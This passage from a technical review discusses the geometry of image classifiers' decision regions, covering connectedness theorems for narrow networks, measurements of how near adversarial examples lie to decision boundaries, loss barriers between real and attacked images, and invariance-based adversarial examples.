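Percolation could explain why a path exists, but not why it would be simple. A chain of tiny cubes can turn at every step, yet in trained networks a path between two real photographs often needs only one bend. Vrabel and colleagues tentatively attribute this to implicit regularisation, the tendency of training to produce simple functions even when nobody builds in a preference for them. One form of simplicity would be a prediction that stays the same between similar inputs.

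They offer several ideas about how this might happen and call all of them speculative. One starts from an earlier theoretical result that training limits how sharply a network's output can curve as the input changes. If the second derivative of a score along a line of length D is never larger than K, the score departs from a straight-line change by at most

K·D²/8

This is less useful the farther apart the images are. If two CIFAR images have a root-mean-square difference of 0.3 per pixel value, D² is 0.09 × 3,072, or about 276. Even a modest K of 0.1 then allows a score to depart by 3.5, which can easily change the label. The limit would have to be very tight to keep the lines between ordinary photographs free of barriers.

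Another idea comes from a theory of extremely wide networks, in which a trained network's prediction is a kind of weighted average of the training labels, with more weight on training images that resemble the input. A blend of two dog photographs probably resembles other dogs more than it resembles trucks, so it should keep the label "dog". The same reasoning doesn't support that conclusion for a doctored photograph of a cat, because the training images most like it are cats.

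The networks in these experiments also had explicit regularisation. Vrabel and colleagues trained their smaller CIFAR-10 networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and a slight penalty on large weights. They used a vision transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which favours solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. Any of these methods could have helped straighten the paths. Comparing the same network trained with and without them would show how much of the effect remains.

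Memorisation may explain the simplest cases. In one of the small CIFAR-10 networks, some pairs of test images had no barrier on the straight line between them. Vrabel and colleagues suspect that these images also appear in the training data and that the network had memorised them.

### Narrow networks

The theorem of Nguyen and colleagues requires neither random weights nor high dimensions. Its proof works backwards from the output. The scores are an affine function of the last hidden layer, so the values in that layer that lead to a given class form a convex set, which is connected. The activation function is strictly increasing and reaches every real number, so it has a continuous inverse, and undoing it keeps the set connected. The values that the preceding affine step maps into this set are also connected, because the layer is no wider than the one before and its weight matrix has full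 rank. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that the inputs assigned to the class form a connected set.

The argument fails if a layer is wider than the one before it. The inputs then map to only a thin slice of the wider layer's space, and a connected set in that space can cross the slice in two separate places.

Nguyen and colleagues also proved a version for networks with a single hidden layer that allows more activation functions. *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks* (Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder, 2018) extended the approach to ordinary ReLU, with a weaker conclusion.

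| Theorem | Limit on width | Activation function | Full-rank weights needed? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, any depth | No layer wider than the one before, up to the last hidden layer | Continuous, strictly increasing, reaches every real number | Yes | Every region is connected |
| Nguyen and colleagues, one hidden layer | Hidden layer no wider than the input | Continuous, strictly increasing | Yes | Every region is connected |
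| Beise and colleagues | No layer wider than the input | Continuous and strictly monotonic, or ReLU | No | Every piece of every region is unbounded |

An unbounded piece extends infinitely far in some direction, so no other region can completely surround it. A network with two inputs and at most two units per layer therefore could not produce the earlier example of a "cat" disc surrounded by "dog", because the disc is bounded. Beise and colleagues tried to train ReLU networks to separate points on an inner sphere from points on an outer one, in 2, 3, 8 and 20 dimensions. None of the 1,200 training runs reached perfect accuracy when the layers were as wide as the input, but some runs did when each layer had one more unit.

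A region that is forced to be connected can include images that belong to another class. Nguyen and colleagues made two classes by rotating one handwritten 1. The first contained nearly upright versions, turned by at most 5 degrees. The second contained versions turned by 15 to 20 degrees in either direction, so it had two separate parts. They trained a network with 784 hidden units, as many as the input has pixels, until it made no errors on the training images. By the theorem, the network had to connect the two parts of the second class. They built a path between the parts that passed through a slightly altered upright digit, and the network confidently assigned all of the roughly 20,000 images sampled along it to the rotated class. They conclude that simplifying a classifier is the wrong way to protect it, because a classifier needs enough width to keep such parts separate.

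These theorems apply to the whole input space, including points that are not valid images. Beise and colleagues give an example of a narrow network with two inputs in which a region splits into separate pieces when the inputs are restricted to a square, and show that the same can happen with leaky ReLU. For images, a guaranteed path might therefore have to pass through pixel values below 0 or above 1.

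The networks in the path experiments are too wide for the theorems to apply. The fully connected network that Vrabel and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 has 3,072 inputs and 4,096 units in its first hidden layer. The first layer of their small convolutional network computes more than 57,000 values from the same 3,072 inputs. GoogLeNet's first layer computes 64 × 112 × 112 = 802,816 values from 150,528 inputs. The regions of these networks may still be connected, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

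The two explanations could be tested against each other. The width theorems hold for any input dimension, while the percolation argument depends on the dimension and doesn't restrict width. If percolation is the reason, separate pieces should become rarer in wide networks as the input dimension grows. Vrabel and colleagues found paths at two input sizes, but they didn't vary the size while keeping the rest of the network comparable.

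## Are adversarial examples isolated points or parts of larger regions?

In the path experiments, adversarial examples lie in the same connected region as ordinary images with the same label. But a path doesn't show how much of that region is near the source image. The wrong label might occur there only in tiny patches, or over a broad area that many different small changes would reach. The measurements so far favour the broad area, though the most detailed ones cover only 100 photographs.

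### Pockets or broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. To explain how a network could do well on test images when nearly all of them have such pockets nearby, they compared the pockets to the rational numbers. A number picked at random from the real line is almost certainly irrational, yet there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. They offered this only as a possible explanation and said they didn't know how often adversarial examples occur.

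Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the comparison between adversarial examples and rational numbers with a toy classifier. It separates positive from negative numbers but mislabels every rational number. It is right about a random real number with probability 1, yet there are misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to every number. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

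A neural network can't behave exactly like the toy classifier, because its scores are continuous. If a wrong class outscores every other class by at least m at some input, and this margin has Lipschitz constant L, the network predicts the same class everywhere within m/L of that input. Every adversarial example that isn't exactly on a decision boundary is therefore surrounded by a small ball of inputs with the same wrong label. The open question is how far the wrong labels extend beyond that ball, and in how many directions.

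Goodfellow and colleagues expected adversarial examples to lie in large regions. If a network is close to linear, any large enough change that points partly in the direction of rising loss will cross the decision boundary. Going further in the same direction should keep the label wrong, and slightly different directions should work too. Networks trained for the same task should share many adversarial examples because they learn similar weights. If adversarial examples lay in tiny regions instead, going further should soon bring back the correct label, and two networks would have no obvious reason to share those regions.

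Goodfellow and colleagues moved a handwritten 4 along the FGSM direction and recorded an MNIST network's scores. The scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range. This test covered only one image on one line, but Szegedy and colleagues, who introduced the idea of adversarial pockets, reported more evidence. For each of three small MNIST networks, they took the smallest changes that fooled it and enlarged them by about 40%. All the enlarged changes still fooled the network they were made for. The enlarged changes made for one network also fooled a second network, trained on the other half of the data, 43% of the time, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size.

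In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to count the mutually perpendicular directions in which changing an image makes it adversarial. For two fully connected MNIST networks, they report that the adversarial examples that fool both form a 25-dimensional space.

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, found a flaw in this count. The earlier method constructs perpendicular directions and then clips any pixel value below 0 or above 1, which changes the directions. When Paiton and colleagues applied the method to 100 MNIST images, no two directions were still exactly perpendicular after clipping. Twenty-five directions can span 25 dimensions without being perpendicular, so the count may still be right. But if the clipped directions are close to one another, they cover much less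 of the space than 25 perpendicular directions would.

### How far away the boundary is

Paiton and colleagues built the pixel limits into the search itself. For each image, their method works as follows:

1. Find the shortest change that gives the image any wrong label while all pixel values stay between 0 and 1.
2. Find the shortest such change that is perpendicular to the first.
3. Continue in the same way, with each new change perpendicular to all the earlier ones.

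The experiment used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. The search was limited to 50 directions per image and reached that limit for every image. The experiment compared a normally trained ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, and repeated the comparison with a larger network, WideResNet-70-16.

They also report the accuracy after changes of various lengths along the first ten directions. Dividing by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of the 100 images whose label has changed:

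| Length of the change | Ordinary training, 1st direction | Ordinary training, 10th direction | Adversarial training, 1st direction | Adversarial training, 10th direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

A change of length 0.25, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, shifts each value by just over one grey level. With ordinary training, a change of that size was enough to change the classification of 98 of the 100 images in the best direction and 89 in the tenth-best. Paiton and colleagues found that the distance to the boundary rises most over the first few directions and then slowly. For the ordinarily trained network, the changes become noticeable to the eye only beyond the fiftieth direction.

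A single flat boundary would not produce these numbers. If the shortest distance to such a boundary is r, a direction at an angle θ to the shortest route reaches it at a distance of r/cos θ. For any k perpendicular directions, the squares of the cosines add up to at most 1, so at least one cosine is no larger than 1/√k, and the farthest of the k boundary points is at least r√k away. With ten directions, that is 3.2 times the shortest distance, so an image whose tenth direction reaches the boundary within 0.25 should have its nearest boundary within 0.08. But 89 images had a boundary within 0.25 along the tenth direction, and only 46 had one within 0.1 along the first. For at least 43 images, the distance along the tenth direction was therefore too short for a single flat boundary.

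Some of the 50 directions found by the search lead to different wrong classes, each with its own boundary, but this only partly explains why there are so many. If all ten class scores were affine, the label would depend on only nine score differences. Each direction found would account for one of them, so after nine directions no perpendicular change could alter the label, ignoring pixel limits and search errors. Since the search found more than nine, the boundaries must also bend.

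The directions are only the axes of a 50-dimensional subspace, and the boundary could be far away between them. Paiton and colleagues therefore sampled 100 random directions in each subspace and measured the distance to the boundary along each. The boundary was mostly about as far away in these directions as along the axes, but occasionally much farther. The distances and their spread grew smoothly with the subspace's dimension.

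These samples omit some directions because Paiton and colleagues counted a direction only if it reached the boundary before leaving the valid pixel range. In some subspaces, this excluded up to 60% of the directions for the ordinary network and up to 40% for the adversarially trained one. The excluded directions are probably those with the longest distances to the boundary, since a direction is more likely to leave the range if the boundary is far away. The problem is worse on MNIST, where most pixels are already close to black or white. For the ordinary MNIST network, the boundary was out of range in 90% of the sampled directions in six-dimensional subspaces, and the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the images.

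A hundred samples are also few for 50 dimensions. Each coordinate can be positive or negative, which divides the subspace into 2^50 (about 10^15) sectors. The samples can fall in at most 100 of them.

The search may also have missed closer sets of directions, so the measured distances are upper limits. It always takes the shortest change first, which can leave only poor choices for later. In the flat example, it would find one direction and then nothing, even though ten perpendicular directions all reach the boundary at 3.2 times the shortest distance.

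Paiton and colleagues conclude that their results support the view that adversarial examples occupy large, dense regions. They also conclude that the results refute both the idea that adversarial examples lie in isolated pockets and a later proposal that sharp protrusions of the decision boundary cause them. The results are strong evidence against isolated pockets, since the wrong labels begin at a similar distance in dozens of independent directions. They don't refute Szegedy and colleagues' proposal that adversarial examples are hard to find by random sampling, which can be true even when the region is huge.

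The subspaces also don't directly show whether adversarial examples form connected regions. The search accepts any wrong label, so the network may assign inputs just past the boundary to several different classes. After adversarial training, the wrong labels around an image were spread more evenly over the classes in eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes for ResNet-50, but in only six for the larger network. Paiton and colleagues interpret this as a weaker link between closeness in input space and similarity in meaning.

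### Flat in most directions, curved in a few

Cutting a boundary with a plane that contains the line perpendicular to it at a point shows how the boundary bends there. The cut is a curve whose curvature at the point is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle that fits the curve best there, so a straight cut has zero curvature. Turning the plane around the perpendicular line gives different cuts. The principal directions are the mutually perpendicular directions along the boundary in which the curvature takes its most extreme values, and those values are the principal curvatures. A boundary in the CIFAR-10 input space has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point.

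Paiton and colleagues call the boundary's curvature positive if it bends around the image and negative if it bends away. At the boundary point closest to the image, a positive curvature must have a radius at least as large as the distance to the image. If the boundary bent more tightly, some other part of it would be closer.

Fawzi and colleagues measured the principal curvatures of the decision boundaries of two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points closest to 1,000 validation images. Most of the curvatures were near zero, so the boundaries were almost flat in most directions at those points.

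The few curved directions were largely the same across images. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions around 100 training images and extracted the ones these images had in common. Around other images, the LeNet boundary was much more curved along these shared directions than along random ones. The strongest shared directions look like small striped patches.

These directions matter for adversarial examples too. Fawzi and colleagues combined the first 200 into a subspace and added noise to CIFAR-10 images, either inside it or perpendicular to it. LeNet changed its label far more often when the noise was inside. They also measured how much of the length of various changes lies in the subspace:

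- 64% for adversarial changes to LeNet's inputs
- 25% for random noise
- 10% for the difference between two photographs

The 25% is what we would expect by chance, since √(200/3,072) is about 0.25. The difference between two photographs lies almost entirely outside the sensitive subspace. This fits the earlier finding that most blends of two same-label images keep their label, because blending moves an image along that difference.

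Fawzi and colleagues also report that the average curvature near photographs has the opposite sign to that near adversarial images, and they used this contrast to build a detector. Their text gives the average near photographs as negative but their table gives it as positive, so the contrast is usable but it's unclear which sign belongs to which kind of image.

The formulas behind such measurements are in dispute. Paiton and colleagues tested earlier formulas on a sphere, where every principal curvature should equal one over the radius. For a sphere of radius r in n dimensions, a formula that Poole and colleagues used in 2016 had an average error of exactly 1/(rn). The error would be the same if the formula got all n − 1 true curvatures right and added one false zero, which would hardly matter in 3,072 dimensions.

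Another formula, from a 2019 thesis by Fawzi's co-author Moosavi-Dezfooli, had far larger errors. It is meant to remove the direction perpendicular to the boundary, but this works only if the gradient has length 1, and the printed formula doesn't rescale it. Fawzi and colleagues print the same expression. Their curvatures could still be correct if their code rescaled the gradient. Paiton and colleagues accept that earlier results may hold for the cases studied.

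The newer measurements agree with the main pattern. Paiton and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smooth activation function because their formula needs second derivatives. They found both positive and negative curvatures at every boundary point they measured around 50 images. The curvatures were more extreme inside the subspaces from their search than inside random subspaces, which would be expected if the boundary bends mostly along a few sensitive directions. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant, and changing the training method affected both properties much more than changing the architecture did.

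### Paths between perturbations of the same image

Two attacks on the same photograph can find different perturbations. If these lay in separate adversarial regions, any gradual change from one to the other would pass through inputs that the network labels correctly. To test whether a path can avoid such inputs, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *MoCo-EA*, joined pairs of successful perturbations by smooth curves and bent each curve to keep the loss for the true class high along it. All the perturbations on a curve stayed within the size limit of the original attack.

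Almost every sampled point on the curves between perturbations of the same image still fooled the classifier. The experiments used 25 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and three measures of perturbation size. The success rate along the curves was 100% in five of the six combinations of dataset and measure, and averaged 99.9% in the sixth.

Unlike the paths in the earlier experiments, which could go anywhere in the input space, the whole path here stays in a small neighbourhood of one photograph. However, the test only required the network to mislabel every point on the path, and the wrong label could change along it. The result therefore applies to the set of all misclassified inputs near a photograph, which can include parts of several decision regions.

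Kim and colleagues also started from perturbations of two different images and looked for a path whose points fool the network on both. On ImageNet, at least 98.6% of the points did so on average. On CIFAR-10, the figure was between 95% and 97% for two of the measures of perturbation size, but only 62% to 78% for the third. A path is broken if even a few per cent of its points fail to fool the network on both images, so the evidence for connectedness is much stronger for single images than for pairs.

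### Do adversarial examples lie on bridges?

In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2020) proposed that connectedness creates adversarial examples. A network that keeps each class in one connected region has to stretch that region to reach training images that look unlike the rest of their class. Li, Fan and colleagues call these stretches "bridges" and suggest that the bridges pass through parts of the input space where the network has little evidence for its classification, often close to images of other classes.

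The earlier experiment with rotated 1s shows that a forced connection can do this, but it deliberately used a network too narrow to keep the two parts of a class separate. Most image classifiers don't have this restriction.

Li, Fan and colleagues tested their idea on CIFAR-10 by removing the images that should need bridges. They trained ten small networks and labeled as hard the training images that all ten always got wrong. They then trained a deeper network on three versions of the training set: the full set, the set with the hard images removed, and the set with an equal number of random images removed. The network trained without the hard images had the highest accuracy on adversarial test images and was slightly less accurate on ordinary ones.

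The bridge hypothesis predicts this result, but so do other explanations. Some of the hard images may be mislabelled or ambiguous, and removing them could let a network place its boundary farther from the remaining images even if no bridge disappeared. The experiment used FGSM, which Li, Fan and colleagues describe as a weak attack, so part of the gain might disappear under a stronger one. The experiment also did not measure the shape of any region. Li, Fan and colleagues call the test indirect and say that a rigorous one would have to define and locate the bridges.

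Bridges also can't be necessary for adversarial examples. The logistic regression that classified 3s and 7s had one flat boundary and no bridges, yet FGSM fooled it almost every time. A few narrow bridges wouldn't easily explain why the boundary was close to all 100 of the images that Paiton and colleagues examined, unless bridges passed close to practically every photograph. The hypothesis may still explain why some images are easier to attack than others. A direct test could compare images near hard training examples with images far from them.

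### A large region with a boundary close to every image

When a flat boundary divides the input space into two connected halves, a wrong label on the other side can be both close to an image and hard to find. For example, an image with 3,072 pixel values might lie 0.1 from the boundary, about the typical distance for the ordinary ResNet-50. A change of length 0.1 in the right direction reaches the boundary. A change of length 1 in a random direction has a component towards the boundary with a typical size of only 1/√3,072, or 0.018. The chance that this component exceeds 0.1, as it must to cross the boundary, is less than one in 50 million.

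Szegedy and colleagues were right that random sampling around an image rarely finds an adversarial example. This happens because so many directions from the image miss the decision boundary, and the misclassified region beyond it could still be any size.

In high dimensions, most of a region also lies close to its boundary. A cube with sides of length 1 is connected and has no holes or bridges. A point in it is more than 0.001 from every face only if all its coordinates lie between 0.001 and 0.999. In 3,072 dimensions, only 0.998^3,072 of the cube, or about 0.2%, meets this condition. The other 99.8% lies within 0.001 of the surface. Nearly all of a region can therefore lie near its boundary even if the region isn't thin or broken up. Photographs aren't random points in a decision region, though, so the cube can't be used to predict how far a particular photograph is from the boundary.

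The larger a network's decision boundary, the more of the input space lies near it. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, use this relationship to measure the boundary's size. A decision boundary is a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, so a thin layer extending a small distance t to either side has a volume of roughly 2t times the size of the surface. They estimate this volume by sampling points and checking whether an attack can change the label within that distance. Among convolutional networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 with different amounts of dropout, the more accurate ones had smaller boundaries. For fully connected networks, the relationship varied with the dataset. Two networks can therefore have equally connected regions but differ in how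 much of the input space is close enough to a boundary for a small change to alter the label.

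## What happens between a real image and an adversarial one?

When a model gives a real photograph and an adversarial example the same label, its confidence in that label usually drops almost to zero somewhere on the straight line between them. The drop is usually much smaller between two real photographs of the same class. Two groups have measured the drop to near zero, one on GoogLeNet and one on ResNet-50. Their experiments don't establish whether the attack causes it or whether it occurs because the adversarial example still shows something other than what the label describes.

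### A golf ball and a revolver

Vrabel and colleagues started with a photograph A of a golf ball, for which GoogLeNet had a very low loss, and a photograph K of a revolver. They adjusted K's pixel values in 1,024 small steps to lower its loss for "golf ball", with a penalty for moving far from the original. GoogLeNet classified the result, K′, as a golf ball, but it still looks like a revolver to a person.

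They then repaired the line from A to K′ as they had repaired lines between two real photographs, by replacing its highest-loss blend B with a low-loss bend B′. One bend had been enough in their examples of those lines, but here the segments from A to B′ and from B′ to K′ both had barriers. These were lower than the original barrier but still far above 0.001, so each segment needed another round of repair.

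The earlier example of a "cat" disc of radius 1 surrounded by "dog" shows how this can happen. Let A be (2, 0) as before, and let the other endpoint be K′ = (−1.01, 0), which an attacker made by moving a cat at (−0.99, 0) just across the boundary. The straight line from A to K′ runs through the centre of the disc, so the first repair again gives B′ = (0, 1.5). The segment from A to B′ clears the disc, but the distance from the origin to the segment between K′ and B′ is

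1 / √(1/1.01² + 1/1.5²) ≈ 0.84

This is less than 1, so the segment cuts through the disc and has a second barrier. Its highest-loss point is about (−0.69, 0.47). Moving that point outwards, at right angles to the segment, to about (−1.2, 0.8) bends the path again and keeps all of it outside the disc.

A single bend on the vertical axis could also have worked, but only at a height above 7.1. When both endpoints were 2 units from the origin, a height of 1.15 was enough. The closer an endpoint is to the disc, the wider the detour a single bend has to make. The method of Vrabel and colleagues penalises wide detours, so it needs more bends.

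The disc is too simple in one respect, because only its segment next to K′ had a second barrier, whereas in GoogLeNet the segment next to the real golf ball had one too. This is probably because B′ is itself a kind of adversarial example. It is a blend of a golf ball and a revolver, with small changes that make GoogLeNet confident that it shows a golf ball. Vrabel and colleagues note that their way of finding B′ resembles how attackers find adversarial examples. So the segment from A to B′ also joins a real image to an altered one.

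### How high the barriers are

To compare many pairs, not just the golf ball and the revolver, Vrabel and colleagues measured GoogLeNet's loss in 250 steps along the straight line between the two images in each pair, without repairing the line. For the real–real pairs, they drew seven pairs of photographs from each of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet validation set and discarded the two pairs in each class whose endpoints differed most in loss, which left 5,000. For the real–adversarial pairs, they matched photographs from each class with photographs from randomly chosen other classes, and altered the latter with a 512-step version of the same attack. The same filtering again left 5,000 pairs.

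| Loss for the shared class | Real–real pairs | Real–adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Median barrier | 1.79 | 5.99 |
| Mean barrier | 2.27 | 5.82 |
| Median barrier gap | 0.47 | 5.30 |
| Mean barrier gap | 1.00 | 5.19 |

A loss of 1.79 corresponds to a probability of about 17%, and a loss of 5.99 to about 0.25%, not far above the 0.1% each class would get if the probability were spread evenly. So a typical line to an adversarial example passes through a point where GoogLeNet gives very little probability to the class it assigns to both ends. The predicted label has almost certainly changed there, though the loss alone doesn't prove it.

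The barrier gap is also the logarithm of the ratio between the probability at the worse endpoint and the lowest probability on the line. A gap of 0.47 means that the probability falls by a factor of 1.6, and a gap of 5.30 means a factor of 200.

Real–adversarial pairs had much higher barriers than real–real pairs, even though their endpoints were better. The mean loss of the worse endpoint, which is the mean barrier minus the mean gap, was 0.63 for real–adversarial pairs and 1.27 for real–real pairs. Barrier height depends on the endpoints' losses, but lower losses would favor lower barriers, so they can't explain the higher ones. The attack probably explains the better endpoints, because it lowers the loss of one of the two images.

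The 5,000 pairs also differ from the hand-picked golf balls in their endpoint losses. The golf ball experiments used photographs with a loss of around 0.0001, whereas a loss of 1.27 corresponds to a probability of 28%. Many of the real–real pairs must include a photograph that GoogLeNet classified with little confidence, and it may have misclassified some of them. The gap is therefore a fairer measure than the barrier, and the difference between the two groups is even larger by that measure.

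Some pairs of real photographs have high barriers between them. The mean gap for real–real pairs is about twice the median, which indicates that a minority of pairs have much larger gaps than the rest. Fawzi and colleagues show an example in CaffeNet, where the straight line between two validation images with the same label passes through four other decision regions.

### The same drop in ResNet-50

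Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, found a similar drop in a normally trained ResNet-50. They took 1,000 pairs of photographs from different classes and altered one photograph in each pair, using a targeted attack that limited the size of the change, until the model gave it the other's label. They measured the model's confidence in that label along the straight line between the altered photograph and the unaltered one in the pair.

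The median confidence was high at both ends and close to zero over part of the line. For individual pairs, confidence often fell sharply and erratically, and the near-zero stretch was longer than a brief dip. At each position where the median was near zero, at least half of the 1,000 lines had near-zero confidence. The barrier study recorded only the worst point on each line, which could have been a narrow spike.

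This comparison has no baseline of two real photographs from the same class, so it doesn't show how much of the drop is specific to adversarial examples. The GoogLeNet study has one, but for a different network and a different attack. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that the high barriers are peculiar to one model. But both networks are normally trained ImageNet classifiers, and neither study measured the same lines in an adversarially trained model.

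### Do adversarial examples lie near the edge?

Vrabel and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples have weaker connections to real images because they began as images of another class and so lie closer to the edge of the class-optimal set. In the disc example, a position near the edge makes the path more complicated but doesn't raise the barrier. The straight lines from A to (−2, 0) and from A to (−1.01, 0) both pass through the centre of the disc, where the loss is highest. In a classifier with affine scores, an adversarial example can lie right next to the boundary and still have a barrier gap of zero. To explain the measured barriers, the hypothesis would also need to include the shape of the set between the adversarial example and the real image.

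Neither group measured how far its adversarial examples were from the edge of the class-optimal set. Other researchers have measured the distance to the decision boundary, which lies farther out, and their results point in different directions:

- According to *ROBY* (2020), a paper on judging a model's robustness by its decision boundaries, Cao and Gong found that adversarial examples lie near the boundary and built a defence on this.
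- *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes an earlier experiment with random perturbations at right angles to one another. They rarely changed the label of an ordinary image but changed the labels of most FGSM examples.
- Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, report a mean distance to the nearest boundary of 0.37 for adversarial examples and 0.27 for natural images, so the adversarial examples were farther away.

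These findings are compatible. An adversarial example could be somewhat farther from its nearest boundary than an ordinary image is, but have boundaries at a moderate distance in many more directions. Random noise would then change its label more easily.

How far an adversarial example lies from the decision boundary also depends on the attack. DeepFool stops soon after crossing the boundary, so its examples are close to it almost by design. The attack on the revolver kept lowering the loss for "golf ball" for a fixed number of steps, whether or not the label had already changed, so it may have pushed K′ well inside the decision region. K′ could still be near the edge of the class-optimal set, which has a much stricter threshold, but someone would have to measure this.

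### The attack or the picture?

The two groups of pairs in the GoogLeNet study differ in more than the attack. In a real–real pair, both photographs show a golf ball. In a real–adversarial pair, one shows a golf ball and the other shows something from a random other class. The high barriers could reflect this difference in content, and the path between A and K′ shows how. If η is the change that turns K into K′, every blend splits into two parts:

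x(α) = [αA + (1 − α)K] + (1 − α)η

The part in square brackets is an ordinary blend of a golf ball image and a revolver image. The rest is the change made by the attack, which fades as the golf ball becomes clearer. Halfway along the line, the change has half its strength and is added to an image quite different from the one it was made for.

This would do no harm in a model with affine scores, because the influences of the revolver and η fade at the same rate. In a deep network, η may lose its effect sooner. Roth and colleagues give some evidence for this, mostly from a seven-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. Adding random noise to images altered by PGD tended to move the scores back towards the original class. They conjecture that common attacks find changes that overfit to the details of one image. Mixing in half of another photograph alters those details far more than a little noise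 does.

If this is right, the barrier is largely GoogLeNet's high loss on a plain blend of a golf ball image and a revolver image, and the attack lowers that loss only near K′. One way to test this would be to measure the loss for "golf ball" on the line from A to the unaltered K. If that curve matched the one from A to K′ except near the end, the difference in content would explain most of the barrier. Neither study reports that comparison.

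Content can't be the whole explanation, though. Balasubramanian and colleagues also used level set traversal, a search that starts from a photograph of one class and changes it towards a photograph of another while keeping the model's confidence high. For example, they could turn a goose into what looks like a dog, and ResNet-50 still classified the result as a goose. The endpoints of this search looked as foreign to their assigned class as those of the ordinary attack. But there was no barrier on the straight lines from the starting photographs to these endpoints, where the median confidence stayed at almost 1.

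So a tiny change to the endpoint can determine whether there is a barrier, even when the visible content is the same. But level set traversal builds its result around one particular photograph, while an ordinary targeted attack needs only a target class and does nothing to favour a connection to any specific image in that class. The comparison therefore shows that a suitable perturbation can remove the barrier, but not that the ordinary attack's perturbation creates it.

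A more direct control would use natural mistakes, which are unaltered photographs that the model misclassifies. GoogLeNet might classify a photograph of an egg as a golf ball, for example. One could draw lines from images of real golf balls to such photographs and compare the barriers with those for K′. High barriers would suggest that any foreign or unusual member of the class produces them. If the barriers were low, that would point to the attack as the cause of those for K′, though not conclusively, because natural mistakes tend to resemble the class they are mistaken for, and an egg looks much more like a golf ball than a revolver does.

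A second control would separate the two factors from the other side. One could take a golf ball that the model classifies as something else and alter it with the same attack until the model calls it a golf ball. This image would have the right content but also an adversarial perturbation. Of the four possible combinations, Vrabel and colleagues measured two:

| Second endpoint, which the model labels "golf ball" | Unaltered | Altered by an attack |
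|---|---|---|
| Shows a golf ball | Median barrier gap 0.47 | Not measured |
| Shows something else | Not measured | Median barrier gap 5.30 |

The figures are for all 1,000 classes, with the golf ball standing for any of them.

Earlier experiments don't fill the empty cells. Fawzi and colleagues paired photographs by the label CaffeNet gave them, so their pairs may include photographs it misclassified, but they didn't analyse these separately or report loss barriers. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary used only correctly classified ships. The filtering in the GoogLeNet study may have removed some of the most informative real pairs, those with a large difference in loss. In such pairs, one photograph is often typical of its class and the other is not, so they would show whether an unusual but real photograph of a golf ball also has a high barrier.

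Any such comparison would have to match the endpoints by loss, since models are often less confident in their mistakes on natural images than in their mistakes on images that an attacker has optimised. The result also matters for using these barriers to detect attacks, because a detector that responds to unusual content would flag unaltered photographs as well as altered ones.

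## Can an image change completely while the prediction stays the same?

An image can turn into a picture of something else while the classifier keeps its label and most of its confidence. This is the converse of an adversarial example, in which a change that people overlook alters the prediction. Balasubramanian and colleagues produced such changes in ImageNet photographs for four models, using the level set traversal that turned a goose into a dog. On the two adversarially trained models, traces of the original photograph sometimes remained visible.

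### Changes that people see and the model ignores

*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial examples" for inputs that people see as a different class even though the model's output has not changed. They are called "invariance examples" for short.

To change an image completely without changing the prediction, Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier that can run backwards. An ordinary ImageNet classifier reduces 150,528 pixel values to 1,000 scores and discards the remaining information. Their classifier outputs as many numbers as the image has pixel values, but uses only 1,000 of them, as scores, to pick a label. Because it discards nothing, each list of output numbers corresponds to exactly one image. The researchers combined the scores of one photograph with the unused numbers of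 another and ran the network backwards. The resulting image looked like the second photograph but had exactly the scores of the first.

The network's error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, a standard classifier, so unusually poor accuracy doesn't explain the result. Jacobsen and colleagues found the same weakness in an ordinary ResNet-152 by altering photographs step by step until their scores approximately matched those of quite different photographs.

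If we put no limit on the size of a change, the same input can be both an adversarial example and an invariance example. K′, the doctored revolver that GoogLeNet classified as a golf ball, is an adversarial example relative to the original revolver, because it looks the same but has a new label. It is also an invariance example relative to a real golf ball, which looks different but has the same label. Jacobsen and colleagues describe the difference as a change of reference point.

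Without a limit on the size of the change, the definition of an invariance example is very easy to satisfy. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that any handwritten digit the model misclassifies as an 8 would be an invariance example for every real 8. They therefore count only images within a distance ε of the source image. People must also recognise the result as another class, so an unreadable smear doesn't qualify.

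### Robustness to small changes can make this worse

A size limit treats all changes of the same length alike, whatever they do to the picture. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is a change of length 19, but random noise of the same length is imperceptible. A classifier that keeps its label under every change of length 19 must label the pineapple a goldfinch. A lower limit can avoid this error, but the classifier may still change its label in response to an imperceptible change of length 19, so no single limit rules out both errors.

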